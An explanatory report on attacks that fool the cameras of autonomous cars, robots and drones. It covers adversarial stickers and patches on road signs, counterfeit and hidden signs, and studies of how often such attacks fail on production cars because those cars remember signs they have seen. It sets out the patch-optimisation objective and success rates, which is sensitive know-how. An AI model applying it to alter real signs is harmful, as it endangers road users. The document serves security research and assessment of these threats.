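# Spoofing and tampering attacks on the visual signals autonomous systems use to coordinate

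## How machines read visual signals and where an attacker can interfere

A visual signal is anything in a camera's view that a machine uses to decide what to do, work out where it is or identify who is there. Cars with driver assistance read speed-limit signs. Robotaxis stop at red lights, warehouse robots work out their position from codes on the floor, and delivery drones look for marked landing pads. Engineers designed many of these signals for people, long before any machine read them. Anyone who can reach a road sign can paint over it, cover it or put another beside it.

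Spoofing means presenting a false signal as a genuine one, and tampering means changing or covering a genuine signal so that a machine misreads or misses it. An attacker can do either without breaking into a computer. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) counts falsified images as spoofing and stickers or graffiti on a traffic sign as tampering.

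Road authorities have started to write rules for machine as well as human readers. According to Maryland's transportation department (Maryland DOT, 2024), the 11th edition of the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the US rulebook for signs, signals and road markings, was the first US regulatory standards document to guide agencies on preparing roads for automated vehicles. California's version of the chapter on devices, Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), lists the location, condition and uniformity of signs among the factors that affect how well machines read them. It suggests making lane lines at least six inches wide and paying attention to the refresh rate of LED signals, because cameras can sometimes pick up flicker that people can't see. The chapter covers legibility but doesn't mention forgery.

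### What the signals convey

The content of a signal decides what a forger stands to gain from it, and also what a machine could check it against.

| What the signal conveys | Roads | Warehouses | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule | A speed-limit sign | A floor line that robots may not cross | A painted edge around the permitted flying area |
| A state | A red traffic light | A lamp showing that a loading bay is occupied | A light showing that a landing pad is free |
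| An identity or position | A lane marking | A floor code that stands for one spot on the map | A marker at the centre of a landing pad |
| An instruction | A roadworks notice sending traffic to another lane | A written notice closing an aisle | A ground panel telling a drone to hold off |
| Another machine's movement | The car ahead as it brakes | A robot turning into the same aisle | The neighbouring drone in a formation |

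The floor codes and landing markers are often fiducial markers, printed codes such as AprilTag or ArUco that give a camera an identity number and a relative position.

A car can check a speed limit sign against a stored map because the limit may stay the same for years, but it cannot check a traffic light's colour this way because the light changes within seconds. A written notice can say anything. Machines also constantly act on each other's movement, although nobody issues it as a signal. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack in which a fixed pattern on one vehicle makes another vehicle's software misjudge where the first one is. The error changes with the viewing angle and carries through to the software that predicts movement and plans a path. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a hostile vehicle draws a camera-guided car off its route while driving realistically.

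### From a stop sign to the brakes

When a car approaches a stop sign, sunlight or light from the car's headlights reflects off the sign into the camera's lens. Shade, dirt and glare alter that light, and so does anything a person sticks on the sign or shines at it.

The camera turns the light into a stream of images, commonly about 20 a second. A scratched lens or a light bright enough to overwhelm the sensor can spoil those images before any software processes them. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) groups physical attacks by whether they target the scene, the light entering the camera while it operates, or the camera itself. A change to the scene reaches every vehicle whose camera passes it, but a damaged lens affects only the vehicle it is on.

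In the next step, detection, a neural network searches each image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A neural network is a program that has learned from example images instead of following hand-written rules. It may miss the sign, misplace the box, or draw a box around something that isn't a sign. Many detectors find and label objects in a single pass. Other systems send the contents of each box to a separate classifier, which can be wrong even when the box is right, for instance by reading a speed limit of 30 as 80.

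A single image is weak evidence, so a tracker links detections from successive images into one object with a position and a history. It opens a track only after several consecutive detections and deletes it only after a run of misses. One setting tested in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) required four detections to open a track and 40 consecutive misses to delete it. A tracker with that setting keeps following an object through brief detection failures, but it also retains a false object once it has opened a track for it.

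The planner then works out whether the sign applies to the car and where the car must stop. It can get this wrong even when every earlier step has worked. Caltrans mentions parallel roads with different speed limits, where a car can correctly read a sign meant for the other road. Finally, the controller turns the plan into braking. Wang, Luo and colleagues put the braking distance at 30 mph at around 15 metres, so a car at that speed that first recognises the sign from 12 metres away cannot stop in time.

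Each module in this chain relies on the output of the one before it, which Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) call a "critical trust assumption" in *SoK*, their review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. A forged stop sign that passes detection and tracking reaches the planner in the same form as a real one. A robot or drone that reads a fiducial marker may run a shorter chain, from image to decoded number to position, with fewer later steps that could filter out a mistake.

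### Signals that anyone can write

Anyone can read or make most visual signals, and nothing in them proves where they came from. A camera system recognizes a red octagon marked "STOP" as a stop sign whether the highway department or someone else put it up.

Road sign designs are deliberately public and standardized. UNECE's *Convention On Road Signs And Signals* (1968) begins from the premise that international uniformity of signs is necessary for traffic between countries and for road safety. The treaty has been in force since 1978 and has 75 parties, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968) record. Wisconsin DOT notes that consistent use of signs and markings also affects how well automation works overall. Because every driver and camera must be able to recognize these designs, secrecy cannot protect them.

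Computers routinely authenticate messages by checking that each one comes from a party entitled to send it. A painted metal sign has nothing to check in this way. People partly make up for this by using context, so few drivers would brake for a stop sign in a shop window. Adding a machine-readable code to a sign does not solve the problem, because a plain code can be copied like any other print. California's rules also require such codes to be invisible to the human eye, which keeps signs uncluttered for drivers but means that a passer-by would not notice an altered code. For traffic lights, Caltrans points to radio messages from roadside equipment as a source of redundancy.

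Attackers can also reach the signal easily. Gupta and Passerone rate attacks on cameras as needing only line of sight and low capability, compared with medium capability for lidar (laser ranging) and medium to high for radar. Most research has focused on the easiest point of access. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 41 manipulate what the sensors take in.

### What attackers want and what they know

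An attacker may want to hide a signal, alter it, counterfeit it, relocate it or blind the camera.

A hiding attack makes a system miss a signal. An altering attack leaves the signal visible but makes the system misread it, either as something specific, such as a higher speed limit, or as anything other than what it is. Counterfeiting makes the system report a signal that is not there, which researchers call an appearing attack. The attacker can use a strange-looking computed pattern or a good copy of an ordinary sign. Relocation makes the system put a signal in the wrong place. Khan and colleagues describe attacks that shift the box a tracker has drawn around an object, but moving a genuine sign to another street has a similar effect and requires no computing. Moving a sign this way is a form of replay, the reuse of a genuine signal at a later time or in another place.

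Blinding denies the camera a usable image. It is the crudest aim and the easiest for a machine to detect, and the machine can respond by slowing down or stopping. Sometimes the attacker only wants the machine to stop, as when protesters immobilised robotaxis with traffic cones.

An attacker's knowledge of the system matters most for attacks that exploit the quirks of a neural network. The best known of these use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a network give a wrong output when it appears in view. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one whose designer has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. Few real attackers know that much about a car, but NIST explains that studying white-box attacks tests a system against the worst adversary it could meet. In a black-box attack, the designer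 knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the designer has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker doesn't know the target model's internals, so they design the attack on a substitute model they can fully access and then try it on the target. NIST cites research suggesting that this can work because separately trained models learn overlapping boundaries between categories. Carmakers keep their sign-reading software closed, so transfer attacks are the realistic threat to production cars, and a white-box result on an academic model is better read as a warning about what might be possible.

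Real attackers may not bother to compute adversarial patterns. NIST describes a study in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring, without optimising them against the model. Web fraud is very different from road signs, but a counterfeit sign also requires no knowledge of the model, and a defence that checks only for computed patterns would miss it.

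All of these attacks alter the scene or the light that reaches the camera, and intrusion into software is a separate problem. Gupta and Passerone distinguish physical access to a vehicle's surroundings from remote access to its communications and from privileged access to its stored data and programs. NIST leaves conventional attacks on computer platforms to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. A car with flawless software security will still photograph a forged sign and pass the image on.

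### One image or a whole encounter

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack works, so it means little without a definition of a trial. Many studies count each image as a trial, but a driver cares about the whole encounter, from when the sign comes into range until the car has passed it. The two ways of counting can give completely different rates.

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from a detector also make a vehicle cross the stop line. They printed signs carrying published attacks, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often four detectors found the sign in each distance range. They then fed those detection rates into a driving simulator that included a tracker, a planner and a controller, and ran it ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The strongest attack fooled its detector in 71.2% of frames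 overall, but none of the attacks caused a stop-line violation in the simulator.

Distance explains most of the zero violation rate. One attack cut the share of frames in which the detector found the sign from 80.1% to 38.2% at 20 to 25 metres. But at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, and the tracker registered it in time. When the same researchers redesigned the attacks to account for the whole vehicle, the violation rate in the simulator rose to about 70% on average. Even the original zero may be a slight underestimate, because the simulator dropped detections at random according to the measured rates, while real misses probably occur in consecutive frames, which are harder for a tracker to handle.

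Memory can widen the gap further. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that some production cars use spatial memorization, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position. Suppose an attack fails in every frame of the first half of the approach and works in every frame of the second, for an average success rate of 50%. An attack meant to hide a sign would always fail with this pattern, because the car detects the sign early and keeps it in memory, but an attack meant to make a sign appear would always succeed, because one false detection is enough.

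The car's approach can be divided into m stretches, each long enough for the car to detect and memorise a sign. If an attack has a chance x of working in any one stretch, a hiding attack has a chance xᵐ of succeeding over the whole encounter, because it has to work in every stretch. An appearing attack has to work at least once, so its chance is 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With x at 50% and five stretches, hiding succeeds in about 3% of encounters and appearing in about 97%. Using a fuller version of the calculation, which averages over several speeds and memory times, the researchers found that a well-known hiding attack with a 56.8% success rate per frame had a 6.6% success rate per encounter.

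The formulas treat the stretches as independent, but they are not fully independent because the same print hangs in the same light throughout the approach. If the attack either worked in every stretch or failed in every stretch, both results would equal x. Real encounters presumably fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme, but memory still makes signals harder to hide and counterfeits more likely to succeed.

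Few studies test attacks in encounters on a road, and only 15 of the 48 reviewed by Khan and colleagues include any real-world testing. An attack's effect also depends on the driving situation. In *Safety2Drive* (2025), a set of simulated test scenarios, a patch attack notably degraded detection when vehicles passed in opposite directions but had minimal effect in a right turn. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues that because fooled frames do not always lead to driving errors, attacks should be tested on hardware in a closed loop, where the car's reaction changes what its camera captures next.

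### Questions for the designer

Anyone who builds a machine that obeys visual signals therefore has to ask who can alter or fake each signal, and what happens if the machine accepts a false one or misses a real one. Anybody on the pavement can reach a stop sign, while the floor codes in a locked warehouse are accessible mainly to staff and visitors. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic, whereas braking for a false one mainly endangers anyone close behind, so it makes sense for the car to lean towards keeping a detected stop sign in memory. If it treats a counterfeit speed limit the same way, it will keep driving at the wrong speed well past the fake sign. For a drone looking for its landing marker, accepting a false marker is worse than missing the real one, because after a miss it can climb and try again while the battery lasts, but a false marker makes it land wherever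 the attacker chose.

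## Stickers and printed patches that mislead image recognition

A neural network that classifies images draws on evidence from the whole image, and a computed pattern can supply more of that evidence than any real object in view. Brown, Mané and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) with a photograph of a banana on a table, which a standard image classifier labelled "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still fully visible.

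According to Brown and colleagues, image-recognition networks learn to pick out the most prominent object in a photograph because a training photograph may contain several things but has only one label. They believe a patch takes advantage of this by being far more prominent to the network than real objects are. As a control, they pasted a picture of a real toaster into test images. It fooled the networks much less often than the computed patch did, so the patch evidently doesn't work by looking like a toaster to people.

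Detectors find and label each object separately, which makes them harder to fool with something placed elsewhere in the scene. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label their patch as a toaster without changing its output for anything else. But Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove in *SwitchPatch* that in any nonlinear network trained end to end, something in another part of the image can affect the output for a given object. Most attacks on road signs still alter the sign itself.

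### The objective behind a patch

To design a patch, researchers write down what they want as a formula, and a computer searches for the pattern that satisfies it best. Published versions differ in detail but have the same core:

p̂ = argminₚ E [ s( A(p, x, t) ) ], averaged over x and t

Here p is the pattern, x is a picture of a scene, and t is a set of viewing conditions (distance, angle and lighting). The function A produces the image a camera would record with the pattern in that scene under those conditions. The network's score for the correct answer, such as "stop sign", is s, and E is the average of that score over many scenes and viewing conditions. The pattern that minimises this average is p̂. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer maximises the score of that answer instead, as Brown and colleagues did.

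The formula needs the average because a camera on a moving car sees a sign under changing conditions. A pattern fitted to one photograph can fail as soon as the viewpoint changes, so the search has to favour patterns that work across the whole range. But the average covers only the conditions the designer thought to include, and the score comes from one or a few networks whose internals the designer can read. When someone else's camera views the printed patch, the weather, blur and network may differ from those in the calculation.

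### From classifiers to detectors

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) applied the approach to road signs. Its method, RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), produced stickers resembling graffiti or abstract art for a real stop sign. The researchers tested the stickers on two sign classifiers that they had built themselves and knew completely. In photographs from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres), the first classifier read the best stickered version as a speed limit of 45 every time. The second read its version as a speed limit of 80 in 12 of the 15 photographs. They also filmed the signs from a car at up to 20 mph and sampled every tenth frame. The stickers caused the intended misreading in 84.8% of those frames with the first classifier and 87.5% with the second.

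Those rates depended on the researchers cropping each image to the sign by hand before classification, which a car's own detector would have to do. When they cropped more loosely and partly at random, the rate of the intended misreading fell to an average of 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second, although both still usually got the sign wrong. The researchers also took all the still photographs from within 12 metres of the sign, too close for a car at 30 mph to stop.

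Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 pictures and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues attributed the difference between these results and those of the RP2 classifiers mainly to cropping. A tight crop, resized to a standard shape, removes most of the variation that distance and angle cause. A detector has to find the sign and rarely draws its box exactly, so the pattern lands in a slightly different place within the box each time. The RP2 classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, where an attacker may need to alter fewer pixels. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

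Two months later the RP2 team released *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), with a video in which YOLO missed a stop sign with stickers on it until the camera was close. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) reported measurements in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They filmed altered stop signs from 30 feet (9 metres) away until the sign left the picture, and counted the frames in which the detector missed it. They designed the patterns using YOLO v2 and also tested them on Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in the design.

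| Alteration to the stop sign | Detector | Frames missed indoors | Frames missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | YOLO v2 (known) | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Poster covering the sign | Faster R-CNN (unfamiliar) | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | YOLO v2 (known) | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Stickers | Faster R-CNN (unfamiliar) | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Indoors, the poster worked as well on a detector it wasn't designed for as on the one it was designed for. Outdoors, the stickers made that second detector miss the sign in fewer than one frame in five. A preliminary attack by the same team made YOLO v2 report stop signs that didn't exist in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, with the camera within 10 feet.

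Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, printed whole stop signs designed with full knowledge of Faster R-CNN. They photographed the signs indoors from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, and one design made the detector report a person in 87% of the photographs. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, extended the range to 25 metres, which includes the distance at which a car has to react. Their best hiding or appearing attack succeeded 92.4% of the time. In varied outdoor settings, success rates were above 60% against YOLO v3 and above 78% against Faster R-CNN. Against three unfamiliar detectors, they reached at most 90% indoors and 72% outdoors.

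By 2019, researchers had shown that physical patterns could fool object detectors as well as classifiers. They hadn't shown that the patterns would make a car run a stop sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues later found that fooling a car's detector in most frames doesn't necessarily make the car run the sign.

### What weakens a patch

A sign covers a quarter as many pixels at twice the distance, and the fine detail of a pattern disappears before the sign does. Eykholt and colleagues saw their patterns fail at long range, at sharp angles and in poor light, when the camera captured only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering. Drivers rely on these features to read a sign from far away, so a sign that people can read easily in bad conditions may also be easier for a network to classify correctly once the pattern has blurred. This is a problem for a hiding attack, which has to work while the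 car still has room to brake.

In the RP2 photographs, all seven head-on pictures fooled the second classifier, but three of the eight taken from the side did not. Stickers can also lose their effect when they move out of view. In the detector tests, YOLO v2 began to find the stop sign again very often as the stickers left the picture, whereas the full poster kept working because some part of its pattern was always visible.

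Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) argue in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* that cameras have trouble capturing the vivid textures of computed patches at driving speeds, on uneven surfaces and in bad weather. They point out that Brown and colleagues tested their patch very close to the camera and in perfect light.

Printing also weakens these patterns, because a printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen and may render even the printable ones differently. When Brown and colleagues tried a printed patch on a phone app they had not designed it for, it worked only if it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They suggested that one reason might be that they had not adjusted the patch for printing. ShapeShifter's designers recalled in *Talk Proposal* (2019) that turning a digital design into a working print often took repeated rounds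 of designing, printing and testing. Published success rates usually describe the print that resulted from those rounds, so someone who prints a pattern only once may do worse.

An attacker can compensate for some of these losses with a stronger pattern, but Chen and colleagues found that their more robust signs were also more conspicuous. That may not deter an attacker if no one is watching. Brown and colleagues note that many systems run without human checks and that people who notice a patch may take it for art.

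### Patches for unfamiliar models

Recent work focuses on patches that transfer from a substitute model to an unfamiliar one. Much of this work also involves universal patches, each a single print meant to work in any scene.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, developed a patch that hides pedestrians. They designed it using one detector and low-resolution images, then tested it on other detectors and on driving images with at least twice the resolution, in which people take up less of the picture. They also argue that the usual scoring method overstates how well such attacks work. Most studies report mean average precision, a benchmark score that falls when a detector's boxes don't match the true ones closely. A patch can lower that score by making the detector draw a box around only the upper half of a person, or several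 overlapping boxes, but a car would still brake in either case. Cao and colleagues count an image as a success only if at least one person in it has no box touching them.

T-SEA, an earlier transfer patch, looks much weaker under the stricter count. With YOLO v2 as the substitute model, it lowered Faster R-CNN's benchmark score to 53.4, compared with 82.5 for a patch of random noise. But it hid a person from the detector in only 26% of images, compared with 23% for random noise. The new patch hid a person in 31% to 56% of images across seven unfamiliar detectors, compared with 17% to 23% for random noise. The attack does transfer in these digital tests, but a good part of the raw rate comes from covering people with any patch.

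Cao and colleagues also tested a printed version of the patch. A pedestrian wore it while a car approached at about 7 km/h with a phone recording from inside. One detector lost the pedestrian for 2.3 consecutive seconds, compared with at most 0.4 seconds for three earlier patches. It detected the same person reliably when they held blank paper. The loss began when the car was less than 4 metres away. A car at 30 mph would have to brake well before that point, so the result matters more for parking and slow traffic than for ordinary driving.

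In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a single patch using two detectors, then tested it on both and on a third, SSD, that they had not used in the design. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, the patch lowered SSD's benchmark score to 32, compared with 52 for a plain white patch and 56 for random noise. This test was digital and used the kind of score that Cao and colleagues criticise. Zhu and colleagues also placed the patch on trucks in a driving simulator and photographed printed copies in real scenes. They show example pictures from both but give no success rates, and they describe no test from a moving car. Their evidence that the patch transfers to the physical world is therefore much weaker than their evidence for the digital result.

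Jiang and colleagues designed a patch that stays harmless until the scene changes in a way the attacker chose beforehand. They tested it in simulation and on an unmanned ground vehicle, against both known and unfamiliar models. Their analysis also shows that the more effects one patch has to produce, the harder it is to find a pattern that works. Because such patches are possible, sign inspectors can't establish that a strange patch is harmless by testing it once under ordinary conditions.

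### One fixed patch against a driving planner

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, tested a digital attack and a fixed patch on the same four driving planners, which makes the gap between the two easy to see. These end-to-end planners turn camera images into a path without passing a list of detected objects to a separate planning program. Each one scores a fixed set of candidate paths, thousands in three of the four, and takes the highest-scoring one. A small change in the scores can therefore replace a safe path with a dangerous one, and none of the four has a final safety check that would reject it.

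The digital attack slightly changes pixels across the front camera's image and computes new changes for every frame. Only an attacker who has already broken into the camera feed could do that. The patch is a single pattern used for all scenes. The researchers never printed it, but used software to paste it onto other vehicles in the recorded images. They designed both attacks with full knowledge of the planners. The table gives the share of driving scenarios in which the planner was at fault for a collision.

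| Planner | Unattacked (digital test) | Digital attack | Unattacked (patch test) | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The collision rates without an attack differ between the two tests, so each attack has to be compared with its own baseline. The digital attack raised the collision rate by 18 to 39 percentage points, and the patch raised it by 1 to 12. GTRS-DP was the planner most affected by the digital attack and least affected by the patch, so a planner's weakness to one is a poor guide to its weakness to the other. Bouzidi and colleagues expected the patch to have less effect, since one unchanging pattern has to work against every background. A real print would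 presumably be even less effective, because it would also have to work despite distortion from the printer, the weather and the lens.

The choice of test material matters as much. On one recorded drive, the patch raised the collision rate of GTRS-Dense from 8.3% to 33.3%, a far larger increase than across all drives. The study's attack success rate is even less reliable. The study seems to count each recorded drive as one trial. By that count, the random patch succeeded in 42% to 55% of trials and the computed patch in 51% to 69%, although the random patch hardly changed the number of collisions. Without the random patch for comparison, a reader could mistake a 51% success rate for a serious threat.

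### Ordinary stickers, graffiti and dirt

Real signs collect ordinary stickers and paint, so a pattern computed to fool a neural network is a special danger only if it does more harm than these do. The original RP2 tests couldn't settle this because they compared the altered signs with clean ones. Any sticker covers part of a sign, and that alone might have caused some of the effect.

Bayzidi and colleagues put ordinary-looking stickers on images of five German signs and tested 11 modern classifiers. They matched the brightness, contrast and blur of each sticker to the photograph so that the classifiers wouldn't react to crude editing. Up to five stickers in random places, covering as much as 20% of the sign, caused no significant drop in accuracy. When a search program chose the stickers and their positions to do the most harm, accuracy on some signs fell close to zero. Stickers and positions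 chosen for one of the networks cut the average accuracy of all 11 to about 30%.

They then filmed real signs from a car, starting 50 metres away, and compared the ordinary stickers they had chosen with their own versions of RP2 and the adversarial patch. With the ordinary stickers, the classifiers recognised four of the five signs in fewer than 6% of frames. RP2 was much less consistent. Accuracy fell to 1% on the children-crossing sign and 29% on the 30 km/h limit, but stayed at 67% for the yield sign and 72% for no entry. The adversarial patch had almost no effect on any sign, even though it covered the most surface. Bayzidi and colleagues concluded that where RP2 worked, it did so by hiding important parts of the sign, not through its computed texture.

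None of the three methods caused a single error on the stop sign, which was the main target of the original RP2 work. This may be because the classifiers were newer, as Bayzidi and colleagues describe those in the RP2 study as very shallow. Their versions of the older attacks may also have been weaker than the originals, and they ran the road test with only two or three networks per sign. Even so, the result suggests that the 2017 figures may not apply to current systems. Researchers have since tried similar signs on production cars.

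The stop sign probably remained recognizable because its word and eight-sided shape are unlike those of any other sign in the collection. Speed-limit signs differ from one another only in their digits, so a single sticker can hide everything that distinguishes two limits. Someone can do this deliberately without a computer, and people will occasionally do it by accident. The sticker tests don't measure the effects of dirt and fading, which dull the whole sign at once. Bayzidi and colleagues suggest that a system should report a particular speed limit only if the digits that distinguish it are visible in the image.

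## Tests of sign attacks on production cars

Carmakers keep their sign-reading software closed, so researchers can only test a printed attack on a production car by setting up the print, driving the car past it and watching how the car responds. Several teams did this between 2019 and 2022, each with one make of car or one commercial camera unit, and each got at least one attack to work. A later team tried published attacks on four car models, and nearly all the attacks failed.

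### Demonstrations on one make of car

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues placed altered and ordinary speed-limit signs around a test track in Israel's Negev desert. They drove one car around the track for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network. They had designed the altered signs using their own classifiers, with no knowledge of the car's. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

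That 40% is a share of hand-picked designs. The team began with about 1,500 candidates, screened them in the laboratory and printed only a small selection. They never drove the car past the rejected ones, so the result doesn't show how an average design would have done. The figure also depends on how they defined success. On some passes the sign reader froze for about a minute, which they counted as a success. On others the car ignored the sign, which they counted as a failure, even though someone trying to hide a speed limit would want the car to ignore it.

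The security company McAfee used a much simpler alteration, a strip of tape, in its study of advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). According to ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape*, two 2016 Teslas misread a 35 mph sign as 85 mph and accelerated. This is stronger evidence of danger than a wrong number on a display, because the cars acted on the mistake. But Fortune (2020) reported that the trick worked only if the driver switched on an assistance function and approached the sign in a certain sequence. McAfee's Povolny told the magazine that attackers were unlikely to bother until cars were fully autonomous.

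*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) describes a commercial driver-assistance unit that issued a false notification about a traffic sign projected by a drone.

Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested computed patterns on a new car of an undisclosed make. The car could read only speed limits, and it displayed a limit only after passing the sign. The display showed 40 after the car passed an ordinary 40 km/h sign, but not after it passed versions designed to be missed or misread. They do not report how many runs they made with the car, although they measured the same attacks in detail on a research detector whose workings they knew. In a drive at 20 to 30 km/h, the hiding attack worked on that detector in 96.5% of 824 frames.

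Each of these demonstrations proves that a commercial system can be fooled, but they cannot show how common the weakness is, and a team that failed to fool the car it tested would have had little reason to publish.

### Four car models and thirty combinations

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether any published attack works on production cars in general. They used four 2023 and 2024 models from leading US brands, which they estimate represent at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the country in 2023. They informed the companies and kept the models anonymous by publishing a list of five candidates, one of them a decoy.

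Wang and colleagues chose the attacks with the best chance of working. Only three published hiding attacks had already succeeded in the physical world against models the attacks' designers could not inspect: the RP2 stickers, the hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues, and the one by Jia and colleagues. Wang and colleagues produced each attack with two substitute models, YOLO v5, which finds and labels objects in one pass, and Faster R-CNN, which does so in two stages. They made versions for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, and drove the cars past each sign three times at 5 mph in afternoon sunshine. An attack failed if the car displayed the correct sign.

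Three attacks and two substitute models give six designs for each kind of sign. The study covers 30 combinations of design, car and sign, which implies five car-and-sign pairings. Two combinations worked on all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign function, and the other 28 never worked. The success rate was therefore 6.67% (six of 90 runs), compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

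Those two percentages use different units. Jia and colleagues counted frames, as the RP2 team had in its driving tests, while the four-car study counted each full drive past the sign as one trial. Part of the drop therefore comes from the change of unit, and the rest from the change of target.

Three failed runs are also weak evidence that a given combination never works, because an attack that succeeds half the time would fail all three in one test out of eight. The 84 failures together are stronger evidence. If all 28 combinations had the same true success rate, 84 failures would rule out a rate above about 3.5% at the 95% confidence level. The rates probably differ, though, and one or two combinations might work occasionally.

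The average also hides the most worrying result, so it is of little use to an owner. One car's stop-sign function failed every time against two of the six designs, which makes it more vulnerable to these transfer attacks than the academic models in the original papers. The other functions resisted every attack. If every run had had the same 6.67% chance of success, the six successes would almost certainly have been spread over several combinations of car and print, but they fell into two groups of three. Whether an attack worked evidently depended much more on the particular car and print than on luck.

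For the same reason, the earlier demonstrations do not reliably show how other cars will respond. Jia and colleagues' attack fooled the one car they tried, but Wang and colleagues found that this success did not generalise across the models and signs they tested.

### How the cars remember signs

The attacks may have failed because the cars' software differs too much from the substitute models. Wang and colleagues found a second possible cause when they looked at what the cars do after reading a sign.

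Wang and colleagues showed a car a stop sign for one second, hid it, and waited for 60 seconds. Three of the four cars they tested kept the sign for the whole minute. Ordinary tracking can't account for this, because a tracker that processes 20 images a second and deletes an object after 40 consecutive misses would have dropped the sign after two seconds. They concluded that the cars use spatial memorization, storing both the sign's type and its location.

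Keeping a sign in memory after detecting it is sensible for ordinary driving. A lorry can block the view of the sign halfway through the approach, and the sign leaves the camera's view before the car reaches it. A car that discarded the detection at either point might fail to stop.

Memory makes a hiding attack much harder, but the experiment can't show how many of the 28 failures memory caused. That would require testing the same car with its memory switched off, which an outsider can't do. Wang and colleagues describe memory as one major factor that might explain the low success rates.

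### Hiding and appearing over a whole approach

The effect of memory on an attack depends on how many chances the car has to store the sign. Suppose a car can read a sign from a distance d, travels at speed v, and needs to detect the sign for a time t before storing it. In that time the car covers v × t, so the approach contains m = d ÷ (v × t) stretches in which the car could store the sign. The attack's success rate is f₁ in the first stretch, f₂ in the second, and so on up to fₘ.

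A hiding attack has to work in every stretch. If the stretches are independent, its success rate over the encounter is the product of the separate rates:

SysHA = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every stretch, so its success rate is:

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Two attacks with the same 50% success rate by the usual count of frames can therefore have very different success rates per encounter, as far apart as 3% and 97% when an encounter has five stretches.

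Per-frame success rates can even rank two attacks in the wrong order. In the road test by Jia and colleagues, the hiding attack worked in 96.5% of frames and the appearing attack in only 60.5%, which makes hiding look far easier. But if those rates applied evenly over five stretches, and hiding had to work in all five while appearing had to work in at least one, hiding would succeed in 84% of encounters and appearing in 99%. Wang and colleagues report a similar reversal for a hiding attack and an appearing attack from the same earlier work.

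A hiding attack's success rate varies as the car approaches the sign, which weakens the attack further. On a cloudy day, the success rate of the hiding attack by Jia and colleagues dropped to 50% when the camera was 25 to 30 metres away and roughly facing the sign. Even if the attack had always worked at closer range, a car that remembers signs and could read this one at that distance would have stored it in half of the encounters.

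Wang and colleagues calculated that, in the white-box setting, the success rate of a well-known hiding attack fell from 56.8% of frames to 6.6% of encounters. For hiding attacks transferred to unfamiliar models, they give a rate of about 13% per encounter. They also found that some refinements that raised the rate per frame by more than 20 percentage points raised the rate per encounter by only about one. Much of the published progress on hiding attacks may therefore make little difference to a car with memory.

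### How far the calculation holds

The stretches of a real approach are not fully independent, because they share the same print, light and software. The all-or-nothing results on the four cars suggest that these fixed conditions matter a lot.

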